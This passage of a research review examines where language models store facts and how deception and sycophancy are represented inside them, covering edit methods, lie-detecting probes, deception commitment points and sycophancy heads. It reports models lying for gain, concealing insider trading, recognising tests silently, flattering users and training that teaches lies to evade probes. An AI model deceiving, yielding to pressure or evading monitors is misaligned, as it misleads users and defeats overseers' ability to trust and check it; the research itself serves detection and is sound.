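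(P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as possible. The researchers compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. Tracing had located many facts in layers outside the range that ROME and similar methods normally edit, but edits inside that range still worked. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers.

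The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

Those two figures are less informative than they look. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the failure at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. In other, more informative experiments, Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods on five editing problems, several of which resemble tracing more closely than ordinary editing does. The table uses their example of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

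| Editing problem | Aim |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model place the university in Sweden |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. This left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains were in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. Results were similar when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and neighboring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset or another localization method. They did not test models with more than 6 billion parameters.

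### Where information passes and where an edit works

Tracing can identify the layers that contribute to a recalled fact, but editing other layers can also change the model's answer. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score of "Seattle", for a total of 5, and tracing correctly identifies them. If an edit makes layer 3 add 8 to the score of "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though layers 5 to 9 still contribute as much to "Seattle" as before. An edit at layer 12 would also work, provided that attention heads have yet to read the subject's position. An edit to the last layer at that position comes too late because no later attention layer can carry it to the end of the prompt, which probably explains why ROME failed there.

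Hase and colleagues propose, roughly, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Layers are not fully interchangeable, though, since swapping them usually badly damages a model. Hase and colleagues left open how an edit so far from where the fact was originally stored can work so well.

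Tracing helped identify the last token of the subject as a good position for an edit and drew attention to MLP layers, but it does not show which layer to edit for a particular fact. A successful edit is also poor evidence of where the old fact was, since the edit may have overridden the fact without removing it.

### Newer models and backup routes

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined fact lookup in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each. They first froze the subject's representation at successive layers to find the point after which further processing of it was unnecessary. On average, this was at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, so lookup still takes place early.

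They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but no longer works if any layer is removed. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed the representation of "Angela Merkel" only through the chosen layers and filled the others with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the omitted layers were unnecessary. The average path had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Almost 79 percent of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, but only a third of Llama's did, so the title's term "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama.

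Hochman and colleagues also let the search continue into later layers. For more than 80 percent of facts in both models, it found a second path, usually longer and deeper than the first. This is strong evidence that several sets of layers can recall the same fact, but weaker evidence that the models normally use them. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the second paths might be unused remnants of training. They suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any step the lookup needs, whether or not that step stores the fact.

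The type of component most important for recall may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but reports that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention. Editing methods that change only MLP weights still work in Qwen3 8B, which is another sign that edits can work outside the components where recall mainly happens.

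### Thousands of edits

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, also from Meng's group, makes thousands of edits together and spreads the changes over several MLP layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its objective as finding the change Δ that minimizes

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are those of the knowledge to preserve. The first term penalizes failed edits and the second penalizes damage. Making λ₁ extremely large gives methods like ROME, which insist that every edit succeed. Making λ₂ extremely large gives AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that confines changes to directions the preserved keys do not use.

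Facts usually change one after another, so edits are made in sequence, and their small effects on unrelated facts accumulate. If each edit shifts an unrelated fact's value by 1 percent of a full edit, in a random direction, 10,000 edits shift it by about as much as one full edit. Liu and colleagues found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, and the model's general language ability collapsed too. Making 10,000 edits in one batch did not cause this collapse, so the number of edited facts does not fully explain it.

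Liu and colleagues trace the difference to how the weights grow. An editing method that doesn't account for earlier edits can increase the size of the weights in proportion to the number of edits. If the method protects earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the upper bound on this increase grows with the logarithm of the number of edits, so the bound is about ten times as large after 10,000 edits as after one. Their own method adjusts each update so that the weights always match those from making all the edits in a single batch, and its bound does not grow. These bounds assume that keys and required changes stay limited in size, which stops being true as a model nears collapse.

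The table shows their method's results in Qwen3 8B, where it edited only layers 4 to 8. "Unrelated" is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model kept its original answer. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and number of edits | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Unrelated | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
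| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

The method can evidently write thousands of new answers into five layers without the model losing general ability. But on CounterFact, half the edits failed on paraphrases, and the model kept few of its original answers to unrelated prompts after only the first 1,000 edits.

*HiEdit* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to choose which layers to edit for each fact. In its examples, edits to Llama 3 8B still worked after 20,000 successive changes, while AlphaEdit and other methods often produced failed edits or broken text. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding, because the best layer may well differ between facts even if causal tracing is a poor way to find it.

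### Memorized text

Models also memorize passages word for word, including private or copyrighted text that a developer may want to remove. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) asked whether such passages have their own neurons. They built two tests and applied them to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the first test, researchers trained a small, known set of weights on new information and checked whether localization methods could find those weights. This gave them a correct answer to compare against, which studies of naturally learned facts lack. In the second, they used the methods to find neurons responsible for text a model had memorized during its original training, then switched those neurons off. The methods located relevant neurons, and the two tests mostly ranked the methods in the same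 order. However, switching off the neurons for one passage often damaged the model's memory of other passages.

Memorized passages seem to share neurons, so finding the neurons for one passage is not enough to remove it without affecting others. A passage may also be stored more diffusely than a single fact, with no single point in the network containing all of it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that many separate tokens in a passage's opening trigger parts of its continuation, and that the model fills the gaps with its general ability to predict language.

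### In which senses factual recall is concentrated

Saying that a model stores a fact in certain layers can mean that the fact can be read from those layers, that disturbing them changes the model's answer, or that editing their weights can replace the fact. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

With that distinction, the evidence fairly consistently shows that lookup is concentrated in a range of early to middle layers, mostly at one token position and, at least in GPT-type models, in MLP layers. It is spread across many neurons and weights, and for most facts more than one set of layers can perform it. Factual recall is therefore concentrated enough to guide an edit to a broad region, but not to identify a small set of weights that holds only one fact.

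This explains why ROME can easily change a fact even though pruning cannot cleanly remove factual recall. An editor can override an answer by adding just one strong association at a point whose output later layers still use. Removing the knowledge would require finding every contribution to the old answer, including any backup route, and separating each from the other facts that use the same weights. Unlearning methods that target the lookup stage face this harder problem.

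## Deception and honesty

To lie about a fact, a model has to recall the true answer and then give a different one. Researchers have looked for the parts of a model responsible for that extra step. Their results are hard to compare because they use the word "deception" for four different things:

- A falsehood on instruction. The prompt tells the model to lie, and it does.
- A lie for gain. Nobody asks for a lie, but one would help the model win a game or make a sale.
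- A strategic plan to mislead. The model pursues a goal over several steps and hides what it is doing. In one well-known test, GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on inside information and concealed that it had.
- A plain error, often called a hallucination. The model gives a wrong answer because it lacks the right one.

"The capital of Australia is Sydney" could be any of the four. The usual way to tell a lie from an error is to ask the same question without any pressure to deceive. If the model then answers "Canberra", it had the right answer available.

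### Attention heads for instructed lies

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, mostly when it was instructed to state falsehoods. They first zeroed the outputs of MLP layers, five layers at a time, at the few fixed tokens between the question and the reply. In roughly the first 15 layers, this often made the model tell the truth when the prompt asked for a lie, but had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. By blocking attention, they found that information about the subject of the question reaches these tokens around layer 10, and information from words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last position before the reply around layer 13.

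The researchers then looked for individual attention heads involved in lying. The model has 1,024 heads, too many to test every combination, so they searched greedily. They zeroed each head in turn, kept off the one whose removal reduced lying most, and repeated the search with the remaining heads. They used questions that the model rarely gets wrong when asked plainly and almost always gets wrong when told to lie. Zeroing 12 heads, or 1.2 percent, reduced the lies to about the rate of ordinary errors. When asked for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described the founder of Amazon.

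Lying on instruction therefore seems concentrated in very few components. It also looks less redundant than refusal in the earlier toy example, because a few individual heads in layers 13 and 15 each had a clear effect on their own. Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

It is less clear that these heads are specific to lying. A head that carries the word "lie" from the prompt to the answer would pass the same test, since removing it would keep the request from affecting the answer and the model would tell the truth. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the edited model still follows other odd instructions, such as answering in rhyme, and whether it still lies without being told to.

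Steering experiments suggest that lying on instruction and lying for gain share some internal mechanisms. Huan and colleagues computed a lying direction from 200 pairs of prompts and steered against it in layers 10 to 15. The share of honest answers rose from 20 to 60 percent even though the prompts asked for lies. They also steered a simulated salesperson told to sell a flawed product. Steering made the agent more honest and worse at selling, but it still sold more than agents whose prompts made them equally honest.

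The same steering lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test only slightly, from 61.3 to 59.7 percent. That figure doesn't show what else the 12 heads do, because steering along a direction and zeroing heads are different interventions.

### The sentence at which a model commits

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, so researchers can also study when a model decides to deceive. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four open reasoning models in five situations where deception was rewarded but not requested. The models played a card game called Bluff, guided an explorer through a maze while being paid per instruction, recommended investments on commission, sold used cars with hidden defects, and negotiated job offers. A program used the true state of the game to label whether each action was deceptive. In Bluff, for example, a move is deceptive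 if any face-down card differs from the rank the player claims.

The method works in three steps:

1. Run the model repeatedly from the same situation and keep one honest and one deceptive run.
2. Cut the reasoning after sentence k, let the model continue from there 50 times, and record the share of continuations that end in deception, p(k).
3. Repeat with other cuts, using a binary search to focus on the place where p(k) rises most.

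A sentence counts as a commitment point if

Δ_k = p(k) − p(k−1) > 0.3

If 15 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 40 of 50 after it, Δ_k is 0.5. The threshold of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so chance alone should rarely produce such a jump at any given sentence. When human annotators read reasoning that stopped just before the commitment sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent when the sentence was included.

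Merrill and Srivastava then looked for the attention heads involved, using only Bluff. At each commitment point, they paired the deceptive sentence with an honest one the model had written from the same preceding text. They used gradients to estimate how much less likely the deceptive sentence would become if a head's activations were replaced with those from the honest sentence. This estimate resembles the SNIP score, but for swapping activations instead of zeroing weights. They ranked the heads by it and swapped the top 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, stopping when the typical probability of each token in the deceptive sentence had fallen by at least half.

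| Model | Deceptive runs with a commitment point | Heads selected | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 32 | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 64 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.0% | 128 | 8.3% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive runs had no commitment point. The probability of deception may have built up gradually in those runs, or it may have been high from the start. The head experiments cover only the runs with a sharp jump.

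In those runs, the heads transferred well. Swapping their activations lowered the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence by 46 to 75 percent in new Bluff games, and by 31 to 77 percent in the other four situations without further fitting. Swapping the same number of random heads, including ones from the same layers, typically lowered it by less than 15 percent, though by about 27 percent in GPT-OSS.

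Two other controls tested whether the activations had to be honest ones. Swapping in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences worked less well in every model. Adding an average direction pointing toward deception should not suppress a deceptive sentence, and in most models it had little effect. In GPT-OSS, however, it lowered the deceptive sentence's probability by 51 percent in the other situations, compared with 77 percent for the honest activations. Much of the effect in that model may therefore come from general disruption.

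The measure also tends to overstate how much the model's behavior has changed, because it tracks the probability of one particular sentence, and a model can express a decision to bluff in many different ways. If a sentence has ten tokens and each becomes half as likely, the whole sentence becomes about a thousand times less likely, but the model may express the same decision in other words.

Merrill and Srivastava tested actual behavior by steering the selected heads in Qwen 7B, using ten points per situation where deception was already likely. The average deception rate fell from 63 to 52 percent. They regard this result as a lower bound because they steered only the first 50 tokens, and the model could revert afterwards. The effect is still much weaker than the swapping experiments would suggest.

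The labels don't fully separate deception from error. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide that plans badly gets the same label as one that misleads on purpose.

### How well deception probes transfer

If all four kinds of deception left the same trace in the activations, a probe trained on one should detect the others. Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest response. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

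Linear probes detected deception well in some early tests. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested them on strategic deception such as concealed insider trading. Huan and colleagues report that the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They also warn that such probes may detect text *about* deception instead of deception itself, and are not enough for a robust defense.

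Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to spot commitment points in four of their situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers given only the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54, about chance. Those that combined attention patterns with activations scored between 0.70 and 0.76. Some internal signal therefore carries over from one situation to another, but a classifier that scores 0.75 still ranks a commitment point below a non-commitment point one time in four.

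In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found much worse transfer between different kinds of lie. They trained probes mainly on direct false statements, then tested them on four other kinds of lie in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table shows the AUROC of a standard linear probe at two depths. The last column shows roughly what is possible with the right training. It is for a separate probe, trained on each test's own data, that reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

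| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same kind of lie (66% depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

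The transferred probe worked best when the prompt asked for the lie, which is the case closest to its training data. The score of 0.13 in the last row means the probe rated the honest response as more deceptive in 87 percent of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer and suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

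A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to something other than deception, such as harmful-sounding content. In this test, the lie is a claim not to know something dangerous, which resembles a refusal, and the honest response is an admission of knowing it. A probe that associated harmful-sounding content with lies would therefore get nearly every pair backwards. Moustafa and colleagues also acknowledge that differences between their training and test data probably contribute.

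Either way, the signal for each kind of lie is easy to read once a probe has seen examples of that kind. Nobody has shown that a single direction serves for all of them. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations should have helped a probe find a common direction if there were one, but the mixture never gave the best result. (The study used only 1,000 of these examples and did not test its differences for statistical significance.)

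Even for one kind of lie, the signal seems to span several directions. Moustafa and colleagues trained a classifier, removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. On lies told to convince the user, this procedure scored 0.82 at the deeper layer, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary probe. If one direction had carried all the information, removing it should have lowered the score toward 0.5.

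Sparse autoencoder features did not transfer better than raw activations. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same probes on both in Gemma 2 27B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features. Average scores differed by at most 0.04 on each of the four tests, and the probes on raw activations usually scored higher.

### Features labeled "deception"

Developers of sparse autoencoders often have a language model label each feature based on the text that activates it. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labeled "deception" could be used to detect lies, and whether turning them down would make a model honest.

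Researchers adapted a board game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. The model plays that leader when the other players demand to know its allegiance. It will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it lies. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played as few as two games.

In a Gemma model, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying about its side. The same method worked on simpler subjects. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

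These results are preliminary. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the feature labels may be wrong, or that strategic lying may depend on computations too distributed for individual features to capture. Wrong labels seem likely to be a large part of the explanation, because a feature that is active on stories about betrayal need not be active when the model itself misleads someone.

They had more success with insider trading, where the overall pattern of feature activity separated responses that made an illegal trade from those that refused. But the features that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation and trade execution. These features may only distinguish placing an order from declining to place one, which would not help detect lies.

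### Repeated ablation in a very small model

If a few parts of a model produced deception, removing them should permanently stop the behavior. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tested this in DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Each cycle removed up to 50 sparse autoencoder features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, then trained the model for five rounds on false statements alone. The deception score recovered after each of the ten cycles. Meanwhile, perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

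Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and entangled with general language ability, but the experiment provides little support for this. Training a model only on false statements would teach it to produce them even if none of the old mechanism had survived, and such narrow training can also harm its general language ability. Kapelko notes that the experiment had no control that removed random features, so it is unclear whether the chosen features mattered. The deception score also measures how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model lies.

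The model's small size is also a problem, because lying requires knowing the true answer and a model this small gets many facts wrong. It may have learned something closer to a style of false-sounding text than to deception. The study is a reasonable demonstration that features have to be identified again after each round of training, because the old ones stop corresponding to anything useful, but it provides very little evidence about deception in the models people actually use.

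### Reading a behavior and editing it

Probes can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the part of the model where they detect lies best may not be the best part to edit to prevent lying.

Huan and colleagues found that, in one model, the signal along their lying direction was strongest and steadiest in layers 15 to 31, which would make those layers a good place to look for lies. But their interventions pointed to lies forming in earlier layers, where the model combines the question with the request to lie. They suggest that the later layers mainly refine the lie. Editing the layers with the clearest signal would therefore probably come too late to prevent it.

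Diffuse signals are also easier to handle when reading a model than when editing it. Developers can run a separate probe for each kind of lie, as Moustafa and colleagues recommend, and add more when the probes miss something. Extra probes take computing time and add false alarms, but they don't damage the model's abilities because they leave it unchanged. Separate edits for each kind of lie could each do some harm, which could accumulate.

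Some measurements of deception don't identify which part of the model is responsible. *Rift* (2026) uses a statistic called residual rank, which was higher for every lie that two models invented themselves than for a truthful answer about the same fact. Telling the models to hide the lie did not make it harder to detect. The samples were small (24 lies for one model and 11 for the other), and residual rank can also rise with prompt length.

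In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. An auditor can use that information without knowing which heads or neurons produced it.

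Demand for monitors that inspect activations directly is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models compute. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on such monitors.

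A developer could also use a lie-detecting probe to edit a model, by penalizing the model during training whenever the probe detects a lie. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model lie less or by making it lie in ways the probe misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes both outcomes. If training produces evasion, the model is still deceptive and the probe no longer works as a monitor.

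## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means yielding to users, or flattering them, against the evidence. For example, a model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney if the user insists. A sycophantic model may also give up a right answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests, echo the user's political opinions, or praise poor work. Most of the experiments below use factual questions, because researchers can first check that the model gets the answer right on its own.

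*BASIL* (2025) points out that changing an answer when a user disagrees can be rational, because the user's message may contain valid evidence. A good edit would stop a model from giving in when a user merely insists, but still let it accept a correction.

### Pinpoint tuning

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that training a few attention heads can greatly reduce sycophancy. They found the heads by path patching. They ran Llama 2 13B on a challenge to its answer ("I don't think that is true, are you sure?") and on a nearly identical message in which the user agreed. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how much this lowered the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes, I'm sure".

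About 64 heads, or 4 percent, had a noticeable effect. Knocking out heads in order of importance cut the apology rate from 100 to 18 percent. Accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30 to roughly 40 percent, so these heads seem to control the apology more than the answer. This is unsurprising, since the search scored them on the apology.

The researchers then froze the rest of the model and trained only those 64 heads on dialogues in which the model keeps right answers and corrects wrong ones. The table compares this method, which they call pinpoint tuning, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

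| Llama 2 13B | Original | All weights trained | 64 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | – | 13 billion | 168 million |
| Stands by its answer without apologizing | 0.1% | 61.6% | 71.9% |
| Keeps a right answer | 18.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| School mathematics | 33.9% | 25.3% | 35.5% |
| Writing code | 23.2% | 18.3% | 20.7% |
| Shift in predictions on ordinary text (KL divergence) | – | 0.0476 | 0.0026 |

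The side effects of full fine-tuning were worse in Mistral 7B, where accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 65.8 to 8.2 percent. Accuracy was 66.7 percent after pinpoint tuning.

It's less clear how much the choice of heads mattered. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained 64 random heads instead, the model kept 74.1 percent of its right answers on average, an improvement about four-fifths as large as the one from training the chosen heads. When they trained a small adapter across the whole network, the model kept 79.7 percent, and the training did not hurt its performance in mathematics. So the mild side effects probably come mostly from changing the model less, and choosing the heads adds a smaller advantage.

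Pinpoint tuning barely reduced sycophancy on matters of opinion. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the original model matched the user's stated view 83.5 percent of the time, and the tuned model did so 81.3 percent.

### Steering the heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same "Are you sure?" challenge without changing any weights. They trained linear probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave up a right answer from those in which it did not. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6 percent accurate and one on an MLP layer was 97.3 percent accurate. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal.

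They then steered against the probes' directions at each site. The table shows how often the models still abandoned right answers.

| Where they steered | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Sycophancy was easiest to detect in the residual stream, but steering there had almost no effect. Similarly, the layers with the clearest signal for lying were not the ones where lies formed. In Llama, steering in a random direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 9 points, so about a third of the apparent gain from steering the heads could be general disruption. Steering the MLP layers or the residual stream did no better than the random direction. In Gemma, steering the heads lowered the rate by only 6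 points, and by less than 1 point on a set of science questions (from 52.4 to 51.5 percent).

Genadi and colleagues also found that the selected heads attend mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while other heads spread their attention over the whole dialogue. A head that moves the user's doubt to the position where the model writes its answer is a natural target for intervention, though it may also have other uses.

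### A shared mechanism for following cues

If those heads were specific to pleasing users, hints from other sources should work through different ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested four kinds of cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it:

- The user suggests an answer.
- The prompt contains a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.
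- The prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- An earlier example shows the same question with a wrong label.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly until they added a cue. They patched each attention head by replacing its output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue, then counted how many answers became correct again. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching the eight heads that scored highest on this count together reversed 69 to 92 percent of the changed answers across all four kinds of cue. Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. In two models, the researchers also selected heads with one kind of cue left out, and those heads still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the answers that the omitted kind had changed.

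Only the first kind of cue involves the user's opinion, so this mechanism seems unlikely to be a way of winning approval. It also exists before the training that people usually blame, since pretrained models readily follow cues when they read the question as plain text. They seem not to in a chat format, mainly because most of them can barely answer questions in that format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a cue. In chat format, it then followed cues about as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Patching eight heads found in a different chat model undid 54 to 73 percent of those failures.

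Later training still matters. In two open model families, the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Post-training apparently adjusts when and how strongly the model uses the mechanism rather than creating it.

In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread over more heads. The circuit also played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

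In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the heads that respond to a user's opinion from the heads that retrieve an answer. As a control, they used a prompt with no opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved from D to B. Heads that matter for both prompts must be doing ordinary retrieval. In Llama 3.1 8B, those heads are at layer 17 and above, while a sparse set of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a few of these opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads than in Llama.

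Eight of the ten most important opinion heads stayed the same when the user described an answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and several of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Pinpoint tuning and the steering experiments both used challenges like "Are you sure?", so they probably targeted a partly different set of heads from the ones that follow a suggested answer.

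### Different directions, shared heads

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "sycophancy" covers several behaviors with separate representations. They compared sycophantic agreement (echoing a false claim), genuine agreement (echoing a true one) and praise, using only questions the model could answer unaided. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means direction in the residual stream.

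In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly orthogonal by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout. On average across layers, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points and the other two by at most 1.0. Steering in the residual stream can therefore control sycophancy well, and the poor results in the earlier table may be due to the probe directions or the smaller models.

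The difference between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement could partly be a general signal for truth. Every example of sycophantic agreement ends in a statement that the model can recognize as false, while every example of genuine agreement ends in a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the directions relate to honesty.

Separate directions don't imply separate components. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to play characters who agree out of warmth, to gain approval, or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but from layer 14 onward a linear probe could identify the character perfectly from the activations. (Different instructions would leave some trace in any case. Without them, using only situations written to invite each kind of agreement, probes were still right 96.7 percent of the time.)

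The three modes nonetheless relied largely on the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads that Jain and colleagues examined, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two modes, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. For approval-seeking, adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the shift in behavior, but removing such directions from a sycophantic run changed very little. A few directions are therefore enough to induce the behavior, but the model can also produce it without them.

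These results are consistent if one head can write along different directions depending on its input. Steering along one direction can then change one behavior without changing others that ablating the head would also damage. A developer who wants to reduce flattery without affecting agreement should probably steer along directions rather than ablate heads.

### What else the mechanism is for

It is harder to distinguish giving in to a user from learning from one. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that their steering preserved genuine agreement, but in their tests the model already knew the answer. A model can agree with a user that 18 − 12 is 6 without using anything the user said. The important case for an edit is when the model is wrong and the user, or a document, is right.

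Gupta and colleagues multiplied Gemma 2 2B's attention to the cue by 0.1 in every layer. This removed 75 percent of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76 percent of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 85 and 60 percent.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same entanglement in the weights. They used Orgad and colleagues' signed score for harmful answers to select 1,000 weights each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, about one in ten million. Setting these weights to zero substantially reduced deference to users, including on a new dataset and under new kinds of pressure. Reading, factual recall and coding stayed close to normal. By the standards of earlier sections, this behavior is extremely concentrated in weights and looks separable.

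But the pruned models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these would have corrected a mistake. Standard ability tests miss this damage because they don't include such cases. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the search for sycophancy. Repeated searches for sycophancy with fresh examples shared 70 to 85 percent of their weights, so the overlap between sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources is a bit less than half of what one could expect if they were the same ability.

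Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers in response to new text. In their behavioral tests, four frontier models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a factual grader would see the answer made little difference. Both results count against the idea that the models were seeking approval.

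The trade-off also appears between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the answer of a source described as trustworthy only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would favor models that rarely change their answers, even when the source is described as trustworthy.

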